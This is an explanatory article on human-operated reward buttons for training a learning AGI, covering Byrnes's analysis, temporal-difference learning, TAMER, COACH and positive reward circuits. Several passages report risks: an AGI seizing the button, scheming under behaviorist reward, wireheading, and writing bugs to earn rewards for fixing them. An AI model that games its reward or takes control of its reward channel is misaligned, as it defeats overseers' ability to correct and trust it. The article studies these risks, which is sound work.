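# Human-operated reward buttons and supervisor-delivered reward for a learning AGI

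## What a reward button is, and what kind of learner it would train

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. After the program acts, it receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts itself to do more of whatever brought high reward. Usually a few lines of code determine the reward. A chess program, for example, might get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A reward button replaces that code with a person, here called the overseer, who watches what the system does and presses the button when the work is good. These presses are the main or only source of the system's reward. The overseer could just as well type a score into a form, and the broader term "supervisor-delivered reward" covers any setup where a person decides the amount of reward while the system is learning.

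People have discussed the scheme mostly as a way to direct artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could invent technologies and carry out long, complex projects by itself. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, gives the fullest account in *Reward button alignment* (2025). The programmers connect the AGI's reward to a physical button on a wall. The overseer first presses it a few times so that the AGI comes to want more presses, much as an animal given a few doses of an addictive drug comes to seek more. The overseer then tells the AGI that a press will follow if it writes a working app, earns a million dollars, or improves the design of a solar cell, and the AGI (ideally) tries very hard to do so. The scheme appeals to builders because they can judge the solar cell themselves, or hire someone who can, instead of writing code that recognises a good one.

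Whether this would work at all depends on the kind of learner at the other end of the wire.

### How the learner works

Byrnes gives the everyday example of a person who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant and wants to go back. She can skillfully arrange to return, booking a table and working out which bus to take while the road is under repair. She does not need repeated visits to learn this. In Byrnes's view, a future AGI would have the same main working parts as her brain.

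Her *world model* is her knowledge of what leads to what: this bus goes to that street, a booking leads to a table, and a table leads to a plate of food. It makes predictions but contains no preferences. Her *reward function* produces a reward signal when she eats good food while hungry. In a program, the reward function is the code that outputs the reward, and its equivalent in a brain is the set of innate drives. Her *value function* is a learned estimate of how good a situation, thought or plan is. When *planning*, she imagines some things she could do on Friday, uses the world model to predict the likely results, scores them with the value function, and acts on the idea with the best score.

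Reward affects a learner's plans only by training the value function, which picks them. Much of the argument about reward buttons depends on this. Someone deciding on Thursday where to eat on Friday relies on her estimate of how good the meal will be, because she hasn't tasted it yet. If the restaurant has changed its cook and the food is now bad, she will still go, because her estimate is out of date and only the bad meal will correct it. Byrnes describes the learner's life as a cycle in which it picks a plan using its current model and values, then carries it out. Afterwards, its value function moves closer to the reward function. This delay is harmless when choosing a dinner, but if an action can't be undone, the correction comes too late.

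Such a learner is *actor-critic*, meaning that one part proposes and takes actions while another, the critic or value function, evaluates them. It is also *model-based*, meaning that it plans using a world model. When writers say that it "wants" something, they mean that plans leading to that thing get high scores.

The standard method for correcting the value function is temporal-difference learning, TD for short. After each step from one situation to the next, the learner applies this rule:

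V(s) ← V(s) + α · ( r + γ · V(s′) − V(s) )

Here s is the situation the learner has just left, s′ is the one it has entered, and r is the reward it received on the way. V(s) is the current estimate of how good s is, and the arrow means that the right-hand side replaces it. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The part in parentheses is the prediction error, which is what the learner got, plus what it can now expect, minus what it had expected before. When everything turns out as expected, the error is zero and the estimate stays the same.

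In the restaurant example, suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and the first bite delivers a reward of 10. Three situations lead up to that bite: making the booking, coming through the door, and having the plate on the table. The meal ends the episode, so nothing after it counts.

| After visit | Value of the booking | Value of the door | Value of the plate |
|---|---|---|---|
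| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | about 1 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

Value spreads backwards from the reward by one situation per visit. A learner with only this rule would need three dinners before the booking had any value for it, and would take far too long to learn a project with thousands of steps. The diner also has a world model, so she already knows that bookings lead to doors and doors to plates. Once one dinner has taught her that the plate is worth 5, she can immediately plan to make a booking.

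Byrnes responds to the objection that an AGI would need millions of presses before it cared about the button. He grants that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, needs its reward function to fire millions of times before it plays Go very well. But he denies that this limit applies to reinforcement learning in general, since humans did not need millions of attempts to reach the moon. His evidence comes from humans, however, who learn from a new reward with the help of earlier experience. A diner having her first good meal at a restaurant already has decades of experience with things like buses and bookings. An AGI would need to get equivalent experience before the first press.

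*Credit assignment* is the process by which a reward changes the learned value of what came before it. Before the first bite came the sign over the door, the waiter's tie, and the smell of saffron. Under the TD rule, most of the credit goes to what came immediately before the reward, and over repeated visits it stays with whatever reliably comes before. If the waiter changes his tie and the food is as good as ever, the tie loses any value it had picked up. With a reward button, the last thing before the reward may be the sight of a hand pressing the button or, if the AGI cannot see the hand, its own act of sending off the finished work. The same presses could therefore train these two learners to want rather different things.

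### Why programmers would have a reward function to fill

A reward button requires a place in the AGI's design where it can be connected. Byrnes uses *brain-like AGI* to mean an AGI that does impressive things using algorithmic techniques similar to those the human brain uses to do them. He thinks it would be a not-yet-invented variation on actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. If so, its source code will have a place for the reward function, and the programmers can put whatever they like there, as he writes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026).

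Builders cannot sensibly leave the reward function blank. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, another of DeepMind's game-playing programs, which would produce random outputs forever if its reward function always returned 0. He thinks the same is true of people, and that even a desire for justice comes, directly or through learning, from innate drives. He cites research on rodents in which neuroscientists have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that coordinate aggression, and others that coordinate parenting. He also argues from Hume's law, which he concedes not everyone accepts, that a predictive model of the world cannot yield an "ought" because it contains only facts about what is. The MuZero point matters most to a builder, because it holds for that type of reinforcement learner whether or not Hume's law is true.

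This is based on Byrnes's model of the brain, which he describes in *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series that he last revised in January 2026. In his model, the brain has a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its learning algorithms and general layout are inborn, but its adjustable parameters start out random, so its outputs are useless early in life and become useful through learning. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not learn in this way. It contains species-specific circuits built by evolution. Some run reflexes such as goosebumps, and others send reward and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. On this account, a squirrel and a human have broadly similar learning machinery, and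 the squirrel learns to bury nuts because its brainstem rewards it for doing so, much as one learning algorithm can master either chess or Go depending on the reward it gets.

The steering part has no direct access to learned concepts. Its circuits can respond to sugar on the tongue or an expanding dark shape overhead, but "debt", "popularity" and "soy sauce" are patterns that the learning part discovers later, in places that genes could not specify in advance. A programmer who wants to reward "a good solar cell design" faces a similar difficulty, because no simple line of code can identify one. A reward button gets around this by letting an overseer who already has the concept judge the design and press the button to deliver reward.

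In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes calls the two-part picture a hypothesis, though one central to how he thinks the brain works. He thinks connectionist computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly would probably agree with most of it, and that two groups would probably reject it: evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the cortex comes with innate cognitive modules, and people who think of evolution as having "pretrained" the cortex before birth. Byrnes also acknowledges that the picture resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s and 70s of a reptilian core under newer layers, but argues that his version does not rely on that theory's faulty anatomy or false evolutionary story.

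A writer who had earlier proposed that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain is sympathetic to the theory in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, but calls it "far from validated in its details". The supporting evidence he or she cites includes a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had put its specific instructions in those regions. The finding is weaker evidence that the cortex starts out blank, because inborn modules could differ in their wiring while using the same few types of cell.

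There is also a separate dispute about engineering. According to the essay, many AI researchers expect large language models to reach general intelligence without an explicit world model or continual learning. If they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little bearing on AI safety. The button requires only a learner with a reward input, a value function trained by that input, and planning that uses the value function. Such a learner could be built even if Pinker is right about the cortex. The stronger claim, that whoever specifies the reward function largely determines what the system ends up wanting, does depend on the assumption of a blank start.

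### Behaviorist reward

An ordinary reward button delivers what Byrnes calls *behaviorist reward*. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) defines this as reward that depends only on externally visible actions and behaviour, the state of the world, or both, and not on what the learner was thinking. Byrnes named it after the school of psychology that, in his admitted caricature, refused to discuss thoughts and feelings. Examples include points in a video game and a button press from an overseer who has read the AGI's report and checked the bank balance.

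Some rewards are non-behaviorist. A curiosity reward, which a learner gets for encountering something it failed to predict, depends on the state of the learner's own model. Byrnes thinks human social drives, including the wish for approval, are also non-behaviorist. The diner in the restaurant example may feel slightly pleased just from thinking that a friend will admire her choice, before she has booked anything or done anything an outsider could see. An overseer could in principle give non-behaviorist reward too, by pressing the button according to a readout of the AGI's internal states, and that reward would still be supervisor-delivered. Most discussion of the button assumes the overseer has no such readout.

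### Why language models are a different case

People already shape AI with human judgements on a large scale, but the resulting chatbots are weak evidence of how well a button-trained AGI would behave or what would go wrong with it. A large language model picks up most of its abilities, along with many human-like ways of behaving, by learning to predict enormous amounts of human-written text. Developers may then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and those predictions serve as the reward. That reward is behaviorist, since the second model sees only the text, but reinforcement learning contributes much less to a chatbot's competence than it would to a brain-like AGI's. Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that RLHF mostly makes a capable model more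 polite and more to the point, and that developers keep it from going wrong by limiting how far it can change the model. Without that limit, a flawed reward tends to produce harmless nonsense, such as one word over and over. A brain-like AGI would owe its competence to reinforcement learning, so the same limit would leave it unable to do much of anything. Without the limit, the same flawed reward could lead it to pursue an odd goal with foresight. This difference between chatbots and brain-like AGI may be shrinking, as Byrnes notes that language models trained by reinforcement on tasks with checkable answers have often lied and cheated. He thinks his argument would apply to future language models if most of their competence came from reinforcement, which he thought was not yet the case in mid-2025.

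### Older and newer versions of the idea

The idea of training a machine by pleasure and pain is about as old as the electronic computer. In a 1948 report called *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing described a machine whose rules of behaviour start out mostly blank. When it meets a situation that its rules do not cover, it picks an action at random and records that choice tentatively. A "pain" signal from the teacher erases the tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. This is a crude form of credit assignment, in which every entry that is still tentative when the signal arrives gets the credit or the blame. The machine has no value function and does no planning. Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing pointed out that a teacher who communicates only through rewards and punishments can convey no more information than their number allows.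 He wanted the pupil to take orders in some language as well. The reward-button scheme likewise uses language to specify the task and button presses to motivate the learner to do it.

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported the animal experiment that people tend to associate with the reward button. They put electrodes into rats' brains, in the septal area among other places, and gave each rat a lever that switched on a weak current. Rats with well-placed electrodes pressed hundreds of times an hour, and soon stopped when the experimenters cut the current. The experiment shows that a signal sent straight into the brain can drive behaviour without food or any other natural reward. The overseer's scheme differs in that the overseer, not the learner, is meant to control the signal.

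*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the best-known recent proposal to put human feedback into the reward of agents that never stop learning. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton introduced temporal-difference learning in its general form. They predict agents that learn over months or years from their own interactions with the world. Their reward function is a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with both the user and the environment, and combines measurable signals according to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user reports how satisfied she is, and these reports adjust the network, so a little human feedback can guide a lot of learning from the measured signals. A reward button sends a person's verdict straight to the learner, whereas this scheme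 uses it to adjust the network that computes the learner's reward. Silver and Sutton add in a footnote, however, that one may also treat the human feedback as the agent's single overall reward.

Silver and Sutton also criticize one kind of human reward, which they call "prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its results. They argue that this limits how well the agent can do, because it can never discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They don't object to a rating from someone who has eaten a cake and says it was good, because her report measures a consequence. The criticism therefore applies to an overseer who presses the button after reading a promising plan, but not to one who waits until the plan has worked. On safety, Silver and Sutton expect that people can often correct a bad reward function step by step as signs of human concern appear,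 but they say outright that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

Byrnes is much less optimistic about both their proposal and the button itself. He calls the button a terrible plan because an AGI that wants presses will want control of the button, and at some level of ability it will be able to take it. He advises anyone drawn to the idea to "throw this whole line of thinking in the incinerator" and start afresh. He still analyses it in detail, mainly because he expects people to be tempted by it and wants them to know beforehand how far it can get and exactly what goes wrong. He finds it less absurd as a first stage, with the overseer rewarding an early AGI with presses for looking for a better alignment method, though he doubts that this would work either.

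## Choosing what a press means and when to give it

The designer of a reward button also has to choose how the learner will use each press. In Byrnes's plan a press is ordinary reward, so the learner looks for ways to get as many presses as possible over time. But a person who presses the button after a robot turns the right way may mean that the turn was correct, or only that it was better than the last one. From the mid-2000s, researchers had people train small programs and robots by hand in real time, and found that these meanings call for different learning rules. With the wrong rule, training can fail even when the trainer is patient and knows the task well.

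### TAMER: learning to predict the press

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's 2009 paper *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method for trainers who know a task but may not know how to program. The learner estimates how much reward the trainer would give for action a in situation s, written Ĥ(s, a), and takes the action with the highest estimate, without working out where that action leads. The method relies on the trainer to consider long-term effects when she judges each step.

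Human reaction time complicates this, because by the time her thumb comes down the robot may have made several more decisions. TAMER therefore divides each press among recent actions, as Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, explain. An action's share is the estimated probability that the trainer was reacting to that action, given how long ago it happened, and the shares add up to 1. Once an action is too old to receive any more credit, the learner adds up its shares to get a total h and applies this rule:

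Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α · ( h − Ĥ(s, a) )

This is the temporal-difference rule with the discount factor γ set to 0, applied to actions instead of situations, so an action's estimated value doesn't include future presses.

The delay matters more when the learner acts faster. If a robot makes a decision every 33 milliseconds, and a person's reaction is equally likely to take any time from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, TAMER spreads one press over about 18 decisions. If a program moves once every 0.8 seconds, the press applies to only one or two moves. Some later versions use the full value of the press as the target for each recent action, instead of splitting it, and weight the squared error by the probability that the press was meant for that action, as *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration* (2019) describes.

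TAMER can learn quickly. *Deep TAMER* (2017) used a neural network to learn the Atari game Bowling from screen pixels. Its average score across nine human-trained policies beat the trainers' own scores after seven minutes of training and an expert player's after fifteen. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms failed to learn the game even after 50 to 100 million training steps. People can evidently judge play in this game better than they can play it themselves, which is also the hope behind the reward button.

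A builder also has to decide what it means when the trainer does nothing. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) describes a version of TAMER in which the learner changes its estimates only when a press arrives. In Knox and Stone's grid-world experiments, the learner updated at every step, so silence counted as a reward of 0 and lowered the estimate for an action that had earned presses before. The ordinary temporal-difference rule also treats silence as 0, so the prediction error is negative if the learner expected a press. With a button that can only deliver positive reward, silence is the trainer's only way to punish the learner, and she also does so unintentionally whenever she steps away.

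### COACH: a press as a comment on current behaviour

TAMER treats the reward an action deserves in a given situation as fixed, whatever the learner usually does there. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, the worker set a slider between −50 (punishment) and +50 (reward).

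The researchers scripted the dog's behavior. In the first two runs, some participants saw a "bad" dog walk straight through the green, others saw an "alright" dog take a detour around it, and others saw a "good" dog take the shortest permitted route. In the third run every dog took the detour, so all participants saw the same first step. The median rating of that step was +24 among those who had watched the bad dog, −23.5 for the alright dog, and −18 for the good dog.

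MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people's feedback resembles a quantity called the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the future reward the learner can expect if it takes action a now and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose walking through the green is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +5 for the bad dog, which usually walks through the green, 0 for the alright dog, which usually takes the detour, and −5 for the good dog, which usually takes the best route. The experiment's results fit this only partly. The alright dog was repeating itself and should have scored about 0, but participants punished it about as hard as the good dog that had got worse, perhaps because they expected it to improve.

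Their algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) treats the trainer's signal, f, as an advantage and adjusts the learner's behaviour directly:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

Here the policy π(a | s) is the probability that the learner takes action a in situation s, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine this probability. Changing θ in the direction of the gradient ∇π makes the action more likely. A positive f moves θ in that direction, a negative f moves it in the opposite direction, and silence leaves it unchanged. Dividing by π corrects for the learner getting more feedback on actions it takes more often.

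In an ordinary actor-critic learner, the critic computes the prediction error, which on average equals the advantage. In COACH, the trainer supplies this signal instead. A learner trained only this way has no value function to plan with, so COACH would not suit someone building a brain-like AGI.

COACH allows for the trainer's reaction time by applying each press to what the learner was doing a fixed time earlier and, more weakly, to what it did before that. This fading record of past actions is called an eligibility trace. In a test on a wheeled robot with a camera, the trainer could choose how far back each press applied. For a press of +1 or −1, the record faded by half in under half a second. For a press of +4, fading by half took almost four minutes. That was longer than the training time for any of the robot's behaviours, so a +4 press gave substantial credit to everything the robot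 had done since training began.

The robot learned all five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER it learned the three simple ones, such as following a ball, but failed at two that the trainer had built up from parts. It also lost behaviours it had already learned, because a positive press can lower an estimate that is higher than the press's value. Suppose a burst of presses has raised the estimate for staying beside the ball to 5, while the estimate for driving forward is 4. The robot stays, and the trainer approves with a single press worth 1. With α at 0.5, the estimate for staying drops from 5 to 3, which is below the estimate for driving forward, so the robot drives away. MacGlashan and colleagues could produce this kind of failure consistently. Under COACH, any positive press for staying makes staying more likely.

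The trainer in that comparison was one of COACH's inventors, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an ordinary user would fare. COACH also has mathematical limits. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave suboptimally under three kinds of feedback that people might plausibly give, including the advantage feedback it was meant for. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three.

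### What trainers do with the button

Both algorithms assume that a press is about something the learner has already done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people often press with the next action in mind. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a kitchen, to bake a cake. The trainers used the mouse to send rewards between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to show that a reward was about it. They could not give commands or send any other message.

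Although the instructions described these messages as feedback, 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. An empty bowl on a shelf accomplishes nothing, so they must have been suggesting that Sophie pick it up. The learning algorithm had no way to represent a suggestion, so it treated the reward as feedback on the current state of the kitchen and whatever had led to it.

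The trainers also gave more positive than negative rewards. On average 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most trainers already leaned that way in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some said they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have given up on punishment because Sophie didn't visibly react to it. Knox and Stone found the same bias in their records. Of 46 trainers, eight of whom were training Tetris programs that couldn't clear ten lines a game, 45 gave more reward than punishment in total and the other gave equal amounts.

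Trainers' habits also change. Thomaz and colleagues expected people to tire and send fewer rewards, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. In interviews, participants said they had realised that their feedback was working. Other researchers have seen trainers give fewer rewards over time, which MacGlashan and colleagues attribute at least partly to people no longer praising what the learner now does reliably. If an overseer starts pressing less often, the work may therefore have become worse, good work may have become routine, or the overseer may be bored.

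All but one participant still taught Sophie the task, so these habits don't necessarily prevent learning when the task is small. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page reports that a learner designed to account for them learns faster. It recommends letting the trainer see what the learner is about to do, for example by having the robot look at an object before reaching for it.

### Positive circuits

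Kindness becomes a serious problem when the learner adds up reward over a long future. Suppose a robot is ten steps from a goal. The trainer gives +1 for every sensible-looking step and +10 for the step that reaches the goal, where the session ends. The robot can also walk in a circle, and the trainer, who wants to be encouraging, gives those steps +1 as well. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, circling forever is worth

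1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

Going straight to the goal earns nine rewards of 1 and then the 10, and is worth

(1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁸) + 10 · 0.99⁹ ≈ 8.6 + 9.1 ≈ 17.8

A learner that maximises reward will therefore circle. The table gives the same comparison for other discount factors.

| Discount factor γ | Circling forever | Going straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
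| 0.7 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 17.8 |
| 1 | unlimited | 19 |

With γ at 0, the learner considers only the reward for its next step, so it has no reason to prefer circling. At the start both options earn 1, so the trainer can steer it by giving slightly less reward for a step in the wrong direction. At the last step it compares 10 with 1 and enters the goal. With γ at 0.99, slightly smaller rewards would not help, because a circle that earns an average of only 0.5 per step still has a discounted total of 50. The trainer would have to raise the reward for the goal above 100.

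Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, called this the positive circuits problem and looked for it in two experiments. They began with records of 19 people training a simulated car to rock its way up a hill, and modelled each person's rewards. They then had a new learner maximise the rewards from each model at different discount factors. At a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of the 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 1 all of them did. Yet under every model, the learner collected more predicted reward at 1 than at 0. The trainers had worked with a one-step learner, however, and might have pressed differently for a far-sighted one.

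Knox and Stone also had 42 people train a robot live on a grid of 30 squares, with the discount factor fixed beforehand. Success fell as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 contained at least one circuit with positive total reward. Some trainers had tried to adapt, and at discount factors of 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment than reward. Half of the trainers who mostly punished still created such a circuit.

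An overseer of an AGI could make the same mistake on a larger scale. Suppose she presses once an hour while a project is going well, and the AGI values a press a week away at half of a press now. Keeping the project going well forever is then worth about 243 presses, so a bonus of 100 presses would not be enough to make finishing it the better option. She could withhold all presses until the work is done, which removes the hourly circuit but leaves the AGI with less guidance. Even rewarding results can create a circuit if the AGI can undo them. For example, if she presses for each bug the AGI fixes, she also gives it a reason to write bugs.

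### Choosing how far ahead the learner looks

Knox and Stone found another solution, which is to let the work continue after the goal. In the example, reaching the goal ends the supply of reward. If the robot instead returns to the start and can earn everything again, repeated trips to the goal are worth about 186 at a discount factor of 0.99, against 100 for circling. When Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in this form, with 107 trainers, performance was about equally good at every discount factor below 1. With a reward button, the AGI should therefore expect a new project that can earn reward to follow each finished one.

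They then tested what the robots had learned besides the route. Of the 19 that had mastered it at a discount factor of 0.99, 18 could also reach the goal from all ten squares off the usual path. When the researchers blocked the path, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one of 14 did so at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none below 0.9. A one-step learner knows which moves have earned presses, but this doesn't help it when those moves stop working. The far-sighted robots may have explored more of the grid during training, which could explain some of their success from unfamiliar squares.

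Looking far ahead also makes the learning problem harder. These robots could recalculate the value of all 30 squares about 40 times between moves, which is impossible in a world of realistic size. Knox and Stone tried a planner that concentrated on squares near the robot, as a planner in a larger world would have to. The median number of steps before the robot first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250. They suspect that the trainers' generosity with positive reward was again the cause. Familiar squares had collected positive reward while unvisited ones still had a value of 0, so the robot kept returning to the familiar squares.

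A learner with a short horizon is easier to train and has no incentive to circle, but the trainer has to judge every step, and the learner can't find a strategy whose early steps look bad to her. Silver and Sutton call this weakness prejudgement. A long horizon lets the learner find its own way to a result, such as a better solar cell. It also gives the learner a reason to arrange its future supply of presses, which is why some researchers propose short horizons as a safety measure.

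How heavily a learner discounts future reward depends on both its discount factor and the length of its time step. Knox and Stone noticed that earlier projects using human reward had mostly set low discount factors, between 0.7 and 0.9. The exception used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so that learner was also very short-sighted: a reward one second away counted for only 13% of an immediate one.

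### Where the method stands now

The older methods TAMER and COACH show how a learning rule can misread a trainer, but their learners could plan very little and had no model of the trainer's mind. Newer research on real-time human reward still mostly concerns robots and simulated control tasks, and much of it is about getting more information from each judgement or needing fewer judgements.

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) builds on GUIDE, a system that uses a person's real-time scores directly as reward and also trains a model to predict them. The model supplies the reward after the person leaves. To correct for trainers whose standards drift, Pref-GUIDE compares only scores given within a short time of each other, and records which behaviour the trainer preferred instead of the exact scores. It also combines models of several people's judgements, so that one trainer's habits count for less. If a builder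 used such a model with a reward button, the learner would be trained on the overseer's predicted approval for much of the time, and errors in the prediction would then matter as much as errors in her judgement.

Other researchers ask the trainer for different kinds of feedback. In *CueLearner* (2025), the trainer indicates how an action should change, which carries more information than a score and doesn't require her to know the best action. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rate whole stretches of behaviour. The eight participants generally didn't find this difficult, but they often gave different ratings to stretches that scored similarly on the task's built-in reward. The simulated raters that researchers often use in place of people don't do this, so a method that works with them may do worse with a real overseer.

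The plain button still has the advantage of being quick and easy. According to *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), yes-or-no ratings take little effort, but the learner needs more of them because each contains so little information. The study compares robots that ask for a rating at fixed intervals with robots that wait for the person to volunteer one, and measures both the person's effort and the information's value to the robot.

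## A visible button: whether the learner comes to value the press itself

A builder who treats each press as ordinary reward still has to decide whether the learner can see the button. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes argues for keeping it in plain view so that a brain-like AGI will come to want the press itself. Safety researchers often warn that nobody can reliably choose what a trained system ends up wanting, a problem they call *inner alignment*. Byrnes agrees that this is hard in general but considers the visible button an easy case, because a press is a conspicuous event that reliably comes just before the reward. A more abstract goal, such as being helpful, has no such event for the learner to associate with the reward.

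### The task, the press and the signal

Suppose the overseer has promised to press the button in return for a better solar cell, and the AGI works hard on one. The AGI might want a better solar cell, it might want the overseer to press the button, or it might want the reward signal, which is the number that appears in its program when the button closes a circuit. As long as good cells lead to presses and presses lead to reward, its behaviour looks the same in all three cases.

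These AGIs behave differently when a link between the cell, the press and the signal breaks. If the overseer announces that there will be no more presses, an AGI that wants the cell keeps working and an AGI that wants presses stops. If she offers to press the button for nothing, the AGI that wants presses accepts and stops working on the cell. An AGI that wants the signal doesn't need the overseer if it can open the wall behind the button and join two wires. Pursuing the signal itself is called *wireheading*.

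Byrnes does not count wanting the press as wireheading, just as he does not count wanting dinner when hungry, because the hungry person wants dinner, not the reward in the brain that it leads to. In a discussion under his essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he imagines an AGI that understands buttons and keeps a drawer of spares, but could still value the pressing of the real, working button above everything else. Opening the wall to join the wires would then seem like a bad plan to the AGI, since it would wreck the button and make the AGI stop caring about it. If the AGI did join the wires once, reward would follow, its value function would change, and it would want to do so again. Byrnes thinks the AGI probably won't want the reward signal for its own sake under the conditions he sets, but he doesn't rule it out.

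Another participant in that discussion asked why a mathematician would refuse a drug that made her feel she had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. Byrnes guesses that mathematicians want the proof because it would satisfy their curiosity and win them admiration, both of which people find innately rewarding. They would refuse a pill that gave them a false memory of a proof, because it would bring neither real insight nor real admiration. They might well accept a pill that led to both through work on some other important problem. They would refuse a drug that gave them only the good feeling, as they would refuse cocaine. In this analogy, the proof corresponds to the task, insight and admiration to the button press, and the good feeling to the reward signal. This is a thought experiment, and some mathematicians might accept the drug.

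### What has to be in place before the first press

Byrnes expects the AGI to want presses only if the builder sets things up correctly, which starts with the overseer giving it some real presses. He compares this to addictive drugs, which addict people who try them, and doubts that even a deep understanding of how a drug works could get someone addicted without trying it. In his model of the learner, reward changes the value function, while a description improves only the world model.

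But information alone can also change what people want. In slides for a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a donut, reads "600 calories" on the label, and wants it less. De Font Reaulx treats reward signals as observations from which a learner infers what is valuable, so other observations can change its values too. Byrnes's model can also explain the example, since the person presumably already disliked gaining weight and has just learned that the donut could cause it. But by the same reasoning, an AGI could come to want presses from a description if it already wanted something that presses would bring, so only an AGI that wants nothing yet would need real presses.

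Byrnes's next condition comes close to creating such an AGI. Any other source of reward, such as a curiosity drive, has to be much weaker than the button. Ideally, the builder turns the other sources off and resets the value function to zero before the first press, so that nothing competes with the button. Byrnes likens the result to clinical depression, in which music, company and curiosity lose their appeal.

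Drug research suggests that this condition matters a lot. In 2007 Magalie Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the sweet water. In 1994 James Anthony and colleagues estimated from a survey of Americans that about 17% of people who had ever used cocaine had become dependent on it at some point. A few doses therefore don't reliably addict an animal or a person with other things to want. A programmer can remove the alternatives from a machine more thoroughly than anyone can from a person, but no one has tried this on the kind of learner Byrnes describes.

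The AGI also needs a clear view of the press, perhaps through a video feed, and a good understanding of the world before training with the button starts. Byrnes suggests it could get this understanding in a closed training environment, from YouTube videos among other things. Without it, the AGI would see pixels move but lack the concept of a person pressing a button, so the reward couldn't attach to that concept. If the AGI needs a curiosity drive to learn about the world, the builder can't switch that drive off until the learning is well advanced.

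Finally, the overseer needs a record of pressing the button when she said she would. An AGI may badly want presses and still do nothing for her if it doesn't believe the work will bring one. If it thinks she keeps her word half the time, a promised press is worth half as much to it as a certain one.

Byrnes dislikes his drug analogy's implication that using the button could be cruel to the AGI. It would be cruel to addict a person to a drug and then offer doses only in return for obedience, and he expects a brain-like AGI to have a good claim to consciousness. He says he doesn't know whether builders could make presses attractive without making their absence distressing.

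### The learning rule, worked through

The temporal-difference rule shows how value reaches the press first and the task afterwards. On each trial, the AGI finishes the task, sees the press, and receives a reward of 1. Let the learning rate be 0.5, with no discounting (γ = 1), and let both values start at 0. The updates happen in this order:

V(task) ← V(task) + 0.5 · ( V(press) − V(task) )

V(press) ← V(press) + 0.5 · ( 1 − V(press) )

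On the first trial, the press is still worth 0 when the AGI sees it, so the task gains no value. The reward then raises the press's value to 0.5. On the second trial, the task's value rises to 0.25, halfway from 0 to 0.5, and the press's value rises to 0.75, halfway from 0.5 to 1.

| After trial | Value of the task | Value of the press |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
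| 5 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.999 |

After n trials the press is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ and the task 1 − (n + 1)/2ⁿ, so both approach 1. The press is still worth more, but by the tenth trial the difference is only about 0.01. By then, the two values are almost no help in predicting what the AGI would do if it could have either the press or the task without the other.

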